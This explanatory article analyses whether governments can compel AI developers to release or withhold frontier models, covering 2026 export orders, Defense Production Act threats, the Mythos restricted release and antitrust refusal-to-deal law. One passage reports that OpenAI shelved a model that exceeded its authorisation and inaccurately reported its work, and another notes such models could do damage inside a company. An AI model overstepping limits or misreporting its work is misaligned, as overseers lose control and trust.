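# Can governments force AI developers to release or withhold their models?

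## Who decides whether an AI model is released

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. At first, only the company that trained the model has the weights, and it normally decides whether anyone else gets access and on what terms.

Governments have begun to want a say in how AI models are released. Suppose a company has finished a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software and plans to sell it. Its government might want the model kept off the market because criminals could use it to break into computers. It might want the model for its own armed forces, on terms the company dislikes. Or it might want hospitals, banks and utilities to have the model early, so that they can repair their systems before anyone attacks them. A government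 can want all of these things at once, and in 2026 the US government acted on some version of each, mostly toward Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The range of release choices

A developer can withhold a model, release it fully, or choose something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. Four options are enough to follow the legal disputes, because those are mostly about who gets access and whether the weights leave the developer's servers.

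| Choice | What an outsider can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Nothing directly; only the developer's own staff use the model | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Restricted release | Customers chosen by the developer, or by a government, send requests and receive answers | Yes, by adding or dropping customers |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up can do the same over the internet, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls | Yes, for future use |
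| Open-weight release | Anyone can download the model, run it, alter it and pass it on | No |

Hosted access lets the developer keep control of a model after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who called it structured access. The developer puts the model behind an interface through which it can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut people off. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes OpenAI's classifiers, which can pause an answer midway while a larger model reviews the conversation. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, both were unavailable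 within hours, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Withdrawing a model stops only future use. Customers keep the answers they already have, and a rival may have trained its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill Claude. A developer can also lose control of a restricted release when the customer runs the model on its own network. Anthropic had put Claude on the US government's classified networks, and the federal judge Rita Lin found in August 2026 that the company has no back door into its models once it has deployed them there. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) treats this finding as central to Lin's ruling.

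Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards or train it further until it can do things the developer never tested, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that a downloadable model spreads across borders and that officials lose track of who is using it. Seger and colleagues also see real benefits in openness, namely outside scrutiny, faster progress, and less control in the hands of a few companies. They thought that openness had done far more good than harm in ordinary software, but that some highly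 capable future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

Kembery and colleagues break access down into which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which people get it. The options in the table aren't quite steps on a single scale, because a developer can use several at once for the same model. For example, it can give the public a chat window, outside testers deeper access, and its own engineers the weights.

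A government's power over a model's release depends largely on whether the release can be reversed. An official who worries about a hosted model can act before or after launch, because the developer can shut off access. An order to withhold open weights achieves very little unless it comes before publication. Forced publication is also irreversible, so a developer that publishes its weights under a legal order and wins in court a year later cannot get them back.

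Most of this literature assumes that the developer decides whether to release a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is an exception, since it would have regulators decide who belongs in which tier of access. The disputes of 2026 were about whether existing laws let officials do something similar.

### What a government can demand

A government that wants to overrule a developer can tell the company to withhold the model, supply it to the state, or supply it to other people.

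Forced withholding is a government order not to release a model, or to withdraw one already on sale. In the United States, the obvious tool is export control, which requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. A developer that receives such an order will ask whether using a model over the internet counts as an export and, if it wanted to publish the model, whether the government is censoring it.

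Different statutes apply when a government tries to force a developer to supply a model to the state. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legal answer depends on whether the government demands a product the company already sells, a version built without the company's restrictions, or the weights themselves. Seizing the weights would be taking property, and the government would owe money for it.

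Competition law gives governments limited grounds to force a developer to release a model to rivals or the public. It leaves companies mostly free to choose their customers and imposes a duty to deal only in exceptional cases. A law that makes developers disclose how they built a model raises questions about property and speech. In June 2026, President Donald Trump did not compel developers to release their models, but in Executive Order 14409 he told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

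CNBC reported in July that Trump administration officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest AI models, a choice that had belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Choosing which companies may have a model also means withholding it from the rest, so demands to release and to withhold overlap in practice. A government can also punish a developer that refuses by no longer buying from it and making government contractors do the same. It can do this formally through a supply-chain risk designation, which lets it exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds.

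### The need for a legal power

Under US law, an AI developer, like any private company, may keep its product, sell it or refuse to sell it unless a statute, a contract or a court order requires otherwise. Officials who want to override that choice need legal authority, which in practice nearly always means an act of Congress. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

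Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get a permit before releasing a model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a president who tried to create such a system by order alone would lose quickly in court, even with a Supreme Court majority aligned with that president. Trump's June order does not try to create one, and under Section 3(c) its provisions on advanced models cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit.

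So officials look for an older statute that might fit. The export-control statute and one of the two supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic date from 2018, and the DPA is almost seventy years older. None was written with today's models in mind, and a great deal depends on their exact wording. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, partly because one statute covers sabotage by "an adversary" and the other covers manipulation by "any person", as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

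Governments sometimes act without statutory authority. Hegseth declared that no company could do business with both the US military and Anthropic, even on matters unrelated to defence. In court the government conceded that no law authorised this, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Judge Lin also ruled against several agencies that had cut Anthropic off only because the president told them to.

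The rule is weaker when the government is a customer. Nobody can make the Pentagon buy Claude, and Lin did not question its basic right to choose its AI supplier. The legal problems began when officials did more than decline to buy it.

### Limits on a power once officials have found one

Even when a statute gives officials authority, they are still limited by the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act.

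Under the First Amendment, courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. Officials also may not punish a company for what it says in public. That rule decided much of Anthropic's California case, in which Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. It is much less clear whether a file of model weights counts as speech.

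Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property only for public use and with just compensation, which lawyers call a taking. This gives limited protection to a developer that wants to keep its model to itself, because the amendment requires the government to pay for such a taking but doesn't forbid it.

The same amendment guarantees due process, which at its simplest means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Officials can sometimes act without giving notice first if the matter is urgent. Lin found no such urgency when the government barred Anthropic from all federal work and labeled it an adversary without warning.

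The courts' power to review agency decisions is less famous than these constitutional rights but probably matters more day to day. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's statute, skips a required step, or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency cannot give a sensible reason for it. Lin found that the Pentagon's decision had all three faults. The Act applies to agencies but not to the president, so a company that wants to stop a presidential instruction usually sues the departments that carry it out.

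Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and vague language in an old statute is not enough. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A general licensing system for advanced models, based on export rules, looks easy to challenge on these grounds. A letter to one company about two models is a narrower use of power, and it is less clear that the doctrine would apply.

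All of these limits are somewhat weaker when officials invoke national security. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference there but ruled against it because its own statements pointed to another motive. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

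### Orders and requests

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs an export licence for something. The letter covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. It had planned a wider launch but said the government had asked it to limit the release.

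Commerce's order and OpenAI's staggered rollout had much the same effect on customers but were very different legally. Commerce had to cite provisions of the export rules, which critics could then dispute, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. OpenAI had no order to challenge, described its arrangement as voluntary, and said that it should not become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

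The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only", because every later request carried the implied threat of an order like the one that shut down Anthropic's product. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not give approvals for private companies' releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the arrangement as voluntary and raises the opposite concern, that major developers may decline to take part.

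The critics have the better evidence, I think it is fair to say only up to a point.

Rozenshtein relays an account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that the order came only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was and says the letter gave no specifics. If Sacks is right, OpenAI knew that refusing could lead to an order. OpenAI, however, said it agreed because a short delay was the surest way to a broad launch.

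The June order sets up a standing version of the request. Developers may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides under a classified test. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may help choose those partners. Just Security notes that the order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage may last. It also suggests that large developers might still like the scheme because it could protect their position against smaller rivals.

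### The main events of 2026

The dates for the Pentagon dispute come from the National Law Review, and most of the June to August dates come from the Center for American Progress.

- February 24: Hegseth threatens Anthropic with the Defense Production Act.
- February 27: Trump and Hegseth announce that the government will drop Anthropic.
- March 3: Hegseth formally excludes Claude from Pentagon systems as a supply-chain risk.
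- April: Anthropic announces its Mythos model and gives it only to selected partners.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary framework for advanced models.
- June 12: The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both.
- June 26: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- June 30: Public access to Fable 5 returns, according to War on the Rocks.
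- July 8: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- Early August: The administration reportedly finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it.
- August 27: Judge Lin strikes down one of the two supply-chain risk designations.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upholds the other, and Anthropic later challenges the ruling.
- October 13: The framework is still secret, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports.

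## Claude Mythos Preview: restricting a model to chosen customers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic made this decision itself. It let only a limited group of organisations use the model, to find and repair flaws in their software.

### Anthropic's reasons and terms

Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at cybersecurity in its *System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanies a new model. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without a person steering it. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Just Security reported that the British government's AI institute tested the model independently and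 rated its cyber abilities a "step up" from other leading models.

Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, quotes the launch announcement, in which the company warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to developers less interested in safety.

Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own written rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. It also judged the risk of catastrophe low, and thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even after a general release. Anthropic therefore restricted the model on its own judgement, which it could have changed a week later, and not under a published threshold that an outsider could have checked.

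Anthropic had opened an early version of the model to widespread use by its own staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. This was the company's first review of that kind. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that the public learned of the Mythos models about a month later from an article in *Fortune*. OpenAI had held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, though GPT-2 could do little more than write plausible paragraphs. Forrest, a lawyer and former judge, nevertheless calls Anthropic's withholding of its model a first.

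The chosen organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software joined them. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They reached it over the internet, through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never received the weights. They paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote back, although Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

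On June 2, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Forrest puts the original group at 20, but Anthropic's own figure of roughly 50 is more reliable.

The additions also showed gaps in the first group, which Anthropic acknowledged had included few companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. According to *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called an emergency meeting about the model with leaders of large American banks, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley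 and Wells Fargo. Some of those banks may have been among the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. The company said it could not simply widen access, because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards that would reliably stop attackers without also hindering defenders. The White House reportedly opposed wider access too, but this comes from a Wall Street Journal story that reached Claw Times at third hand.

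A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked or weakened its answers in risky areas, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic still divides access this way. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes.

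### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google both adopted similar restrictions within six months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

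Google held back more when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google at first gave the whole model only to selected defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies as examples of these defenders, a group closer to the one that Glasswing missed in April. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach", and the company set no date for wider access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

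OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether instead of restricting it to chosen customers. The company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what work it had done. Limiting access to trusted customers would not have helped much, because vetting keeps a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it, and a model that exceeds its instructions will do so just as readily for trustworthy customers.

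### The American rule on choosing customers

If Anthropic had refused a hospital network or security company access to Mythos Preview in April, the customer could have sued if it had a signed contract promising access. Civil-rights law also forbids refusing a customer because of race. Nearly everyone else would have had to rely on competition law, which by default lets sellers choose their customers.

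Colgate, which made soap and toiletries, stopped supplying shops that undercut its suggested prices. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, leaves a private manufacturer free to decide whom it deals with, "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Later cases on refusals to deal have depended on that qualification.

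In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company carried power to towns and sold it to their residents. Some towns wanted to take over the local business. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere, although it provided both services to other customers and had no engineering reason to refuse. The Court concluded that the company had refused only to protect its monopoly, and required it to deal with the towns.

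*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) concerned a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. For years it sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, but then it ended the arrangement. It refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price, and turned away skiers who brought coupons the rival had issued. The company was giving up immediate sales, and the Court held that a jury could infer it had no valid business reason for doing so.

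Lower courts developed the broader essential-facilities doctrine from a 1912 case about a group of railways that controlled the rail bridges and terminals their competitors needed at St. Louis. Under the doctrine, a plaintiff must prove that a monopolist controls an essential facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably build its own, that the monopolist denied access, and that sharing was feasible. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine.

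*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) narrowed the circumstances in which antitrust law requires a company to deal with its competitors. Congress had ordered local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. Verizon complied poorly, and a law firm that used a competitor's service sued it under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment by the monopolist and by rivals, who might wait to use its network instead of building their own. It also thought judges were ill-suited to setting prices and terms, and that making competitors negotiate could help them collude. The Court did not overrule *Otter Tail*, but it placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of the law.

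Officials have drawn opposite lessons from the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly* concluded that outright refusals to deal with competitors "should not play a meaningful part" in monopoly enforcement. The department withdrew the report the following year. Kades (2023), in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, argued that companies had overread *Trinko* as giving them near-immunity. He mainly criticized a 2021 ruling for Facebook, in which the judge required proof that the monopolist once dealt with the rival, still dealt with others, and gave up short-term profit only to drive the rival out. Kades pointed out that *Otter Tail* would fail that test, since the Court there had treated past dealing as irrelevant. He thought courts should ask whether the company meant to gain or keep a monopoly,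 and that many kinds of evidence could answer that question.

Kades has the better reading of the old cases, but a company seeking access today would have to persuade judges who mostly lean toward the opposite view. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), for example, a federal appeals court held that Qualcomm had no duty to license its patents to competing chipmakers.

Most of the organisations without Mythos Preview face a more basic obstacle because they are not Anthropic's competitors. Refusal-to-deal law concerns rivals and, as Kades said, is irrelevant when a company turns away a customer. The customer avoids that law's strict test but must still show under the ordinary rules that the refusal damaged competition. That is hard to show, because a water utility that cannot buy from Anthropic will go to OpenAI or Google if it can, which sends business to Anthropic's rivals. The analysis would change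 if Anthropic gave Mythos only to companies that promised not to use other developers' models, because that condition would shut rivals out. Nobody has reported such a condition, and the launch partners included Google, which makes a competing model.

### Two orders that did force access

American courts have ordered companies to deal with outsiders, usually after finding some other wrongdoing. In 1945, the Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws forbade members to share AP news with nonmembers and let a member make it very hard for a local competitor to join. The government sued, and the AP argued that interfering with how newspapers shared news would violate the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three in *Associated Press v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution guarantees freedom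 to publish, but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing."

A developer could expect the same reply if it claimed a free-speech right to pick its customers as a defence to an ordinary competition case. However, the order in the AP case stopped members from counting an applicant's rivalry with them as a reason to refuse, but the AP could still refuse on other grounds. The AP was also a group of businesses acting together, which the Sherman Act treats far more harshly than one company acting alone. Anthropic chose its partners alone. The precedent would be much more relevant if several developers agreed on whom to turn away, or agreed to withhold their models.

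The Google search case is the most important recent example. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, chiefly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share with "qualified competitors" part of its search index and some of its data on what users search for and click. Google must also sell them search results for a limited period while they build their own. The order excludes Google's advertising data and bars exclusive distribution deals for search and for the Gemini app.

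Mehta found that Google had used contracts to keep users from rivals, and he ordered the data sharing to repair the damage. He did not find that Google had a duty to deal, and a company that only withholds its product has not done anything comparable. Even so, the order addresses one of the worries in *Trinko* by showing that a court can write workable terms for sharing something valuable and sensitive. A competitor qualifies only if it meets data-security standards, accepts audits and poses no risk to national security, and a technical committee helps run the scheme. A court could borrow those terms for access to a dangerous model. Google appealed to the D.C. Circuit in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing in the meantime, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal there in February.

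### The European test

European law also generally lets companies choose their customers, but it allows more exceptions. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and the courts have worked out when refusing to supply counts as abuse.

In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Northern Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a small publisher from putting all the listings in one magazine. The Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings because they were indispensable for making a combined guide, viewers wanted such a guide and nobody sold one, the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse, and by refusing they kept the market for weekly guides to themselves. In *Bronner* (1998), where a newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery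 network, the Court interpreted "indispensable" strictly. A resource does not qualify merely because the alternatives are worse or a small company cannot afford them.

*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines, which the whole industry had come to rely on. The Court confirmed that all the *Magill* conditions must be met, and said that the company seeking a licence must intend to offer something new, not just copy the owner's product. Three years later, in *Microsoft*, the EU's General Court relaxed these requirements a little. Microsoft had refused to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. The court accepted that holding back technical development could harm consumers even if nobody could name a specific new product they had lost, and that a refusal could be abusive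 even while some competitors remained.

The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 goes further. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars, and it wanted the app to work on Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €100 million. The Court of Justice, answering questions from an Italian court, held that Enel did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable. The strict *Bronner* test applies to something that a company built solely for its own business. When a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, refusing another company access can be an abuse if access would make the other company's product more attractive to consumers. The platform's owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security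 or is technically impossible. Otherwise it has to provide access within a reasonable time, and it can charge for it.

### A security firm asks for Mythos

A mid-sized company that checks hospital software for security flaws might have asked for Mythos Preview in May 2026, offered to meet the same security requirements as other customers, and been refused. Two of its larger competitors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, already had the model. The company would also have had a somewhat stronger claim than a hospital to be Anthropic's rival, because Anthropic had begun selling Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs.

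The firm would first need to prove that Anthropic had market power. Anthropic competed with OpenAI, Google and others in advanced AI models generally and held no monopoly. The firm would therefore argue for a narrower market in models that can find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves, and in May 2026 Anthropic appeared to be nearly the only developer with one. But American courts require market power to last. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on September 3, five months after the Mythos announcement. European courts presume that a company is dominant if it has held more than half of a market for some time. That standard is easier to meet than the American one, but a five-month lead is weak evidence there too.

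The firm's case looks weaker on indispensability. Skilled people found zero-day flaws long before Mythos existed, and the firm could buy Anthropic's public models, which were good enough for Claude Security. Mythos was better, but that does not make it indispensable. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of how often models can rediscover known vulnerabilities, while the cheaper Opus 5.5, with safeguards removed, scored 81.3%.

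However, customers also need Anthropic's approval to use the full cyber abilities of Opus 5.5, and OpenAI and Google keep their strongest cyber tools for organisations they trust. A firm that all three developers turn away might have no adequate substitute. Competition law handles this badly, because none of the three is a monopolist if the other two have similar models, and companies that separately reach the same cautious decision have not broken the law. Only an agreement between them would make the AP case relevant.

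The firm had bought ordinary Claude models but never Mythos, so it cannot argue, as in *Aspen Skiing*, that a profitable partnership suddenly ended. Its strongest argument in an American court relies on *Otter Tail*, because Anthropic was already selling the same service to the firm's competitors at a published price and refused to sell it to the firm. That argument works only if the judge reads *Trinko* as Kades does. In Europe, Anthropic's sales to competitors also help the firm invoke the Android Auto judgment, which would spare it from proving indispensability. Anthropic would answer that it gave a closed group access to Mythos for one purpose and never offered it as a platform open to everyone. No court has decided how the Android Auto judgment applies to a restricted release.

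Anthropic would then give its safety reasons, and it has good evidence for them. It wrote them down when it made the decision, the British tests supported its view of the model, and it turned away far more people than could ever have competed with it. An American judge would probably accept safety as a legitimate reason. The firm would reply that the danger explains why Anthropic refused the general public, but not why it refused a vetted security company while accepting CrowdStrike. If internal emails showed that Anthropic wanted to protect sales of Claude Security, the safety reason would start to look like a pretext. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, so a refusal today would raise that suspicion more than one in May did.

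A European court might be more sceptical for another reason. In *Hilti* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns said that it had obstructed sales of other companies' nails because they were unsafe. The court answered that policing dangerous products is a job for public authorities, not for a dominant company acting on its own initiative. The precedent is not exact, because Hilti was attacking its rivals' products and Anthropic was restricting its own. But it suggests that a dominant developer citing safety would have to show that its refusal was necessary and that lesser precautions, such as monitoring or a ban on certain uses, would not have worked.

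The firm would very probably lose in the United States. It would have a better chance in Europe but would probably lose there too, mainly because Anthropic's lead was so short. Even winning might not help, because by the time a court ruled on Mythos Preview, the firm would be able to buy a better model from several developers. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later. Enel made its request in 2018 and got its answer from the Court of Justice in 2025. The European Commission can order interim measures, but when it ordered IMS Health to license its map in 2001, a judge suspended the order within weeks.

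### Selling to nobody

Anthropic exposed itself to arguments like these by selling Mythos Preview to some companies. OpenAI is far less exposed with GPT-6.1 Astra, because if a developer has never offered a model to any customer, a court has no price to copy and a plaintiff has no favoured competitor to point to. The *Trinko* Court relied on the same distinction, which Kades also stresses, between Otter Tail, which refused some customers a service it provided to others, and Verizon, which had not offered the service to anyone.

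The law thus rewards a developer for keeping a model entirely to itself. The Justice Department's 2008 report recorded a warning from its hearings that a duty to continue dealing could discourage companies from dealing in the first place. The warning applies well to AI: if outsiders had had a legal right to join Glasswing, Anthropic might not have started it. European law protects developers less, because *IMS Health* allows a claim even where the market for the thing withheld is only hypothetical. But the strict *Bronner* test, which almost no claimant passes, would apply again to a model that a developer built solely for its own use.

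Internal deployment can still give a developer a large advantage. Staff at OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before customers could. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It has a point, since a developer's staff can misuse a model, and a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside a company too. Outsiders may also not know that an internal model exists, whereas they can see a restricted release, and its partners can describe what the model does.

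### Who ought to choose

The best argument for leaving the choice to the developer is that wrongly excluding a company is easier to correct than wrongly giving it access. Anthropic can later add a company it should have included, and it added about 150 organisations within eight weeks. If a court orders access for a company that then leaks the model's findings to criminals, no appeal can undo the leak. The developer has also tested the model and knows more about it than any judge. And developers could be less willing to spend billions on training a model if they might have to share a successful one on a court's terms, a worry the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*.

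That last point is weaker for AI models than it was for telephone networks. Kades argues that sharing a digital platform costs its owner relatively little, and Anthropic was charging its partners for every token, so a forced sale at the price other customers pay would take little from the developer. The argument about irreversible mistakes is harder to answer, at least while nobody has safeguards that Anthropic would trust for general release.

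However, a handful of executives decided whose software got repaired first. They answered to no public authority, and the law did not require them to give reasons or hear appeals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the eleven launch partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. This does not prove favouritism, because anybody asked to protect the world's software would start with companies like these. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, millions of small organisations that run its software benefit without using the model.

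The benefit does not extend to organisations that depend on specialised software no partner maintains, such as the control system of a water plant. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people affected makes sense for a company with limited capacity, but it gives a regional hospital network low priority, however badly an attack would hurt its patients.

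Some scholars who oppose a duty to deal do not think that the owner should always decide whom to supply. Herbert Hovenkamp, a scholar of American competition law, holds that forced cooperation should be left to regulation rather than competition courts, and the judge Richard Posner has criticised courts for supplying a regulatory system that Congress chose not to create. Congress did create one for telephone networks in 1996, when it told the local companies what to share and charged the Federal Communications Commission with enforcement, but it has passed no such law for AI models.

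## The export order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export order to decide who could have Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order before any court had ruled on whether export law allowed it.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5.

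Anthropic received the letter requiring a licence for foreign nationals' access, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone but kept its older models running.

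The government kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to the department questioning the order's legal basis and worldwide scope (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

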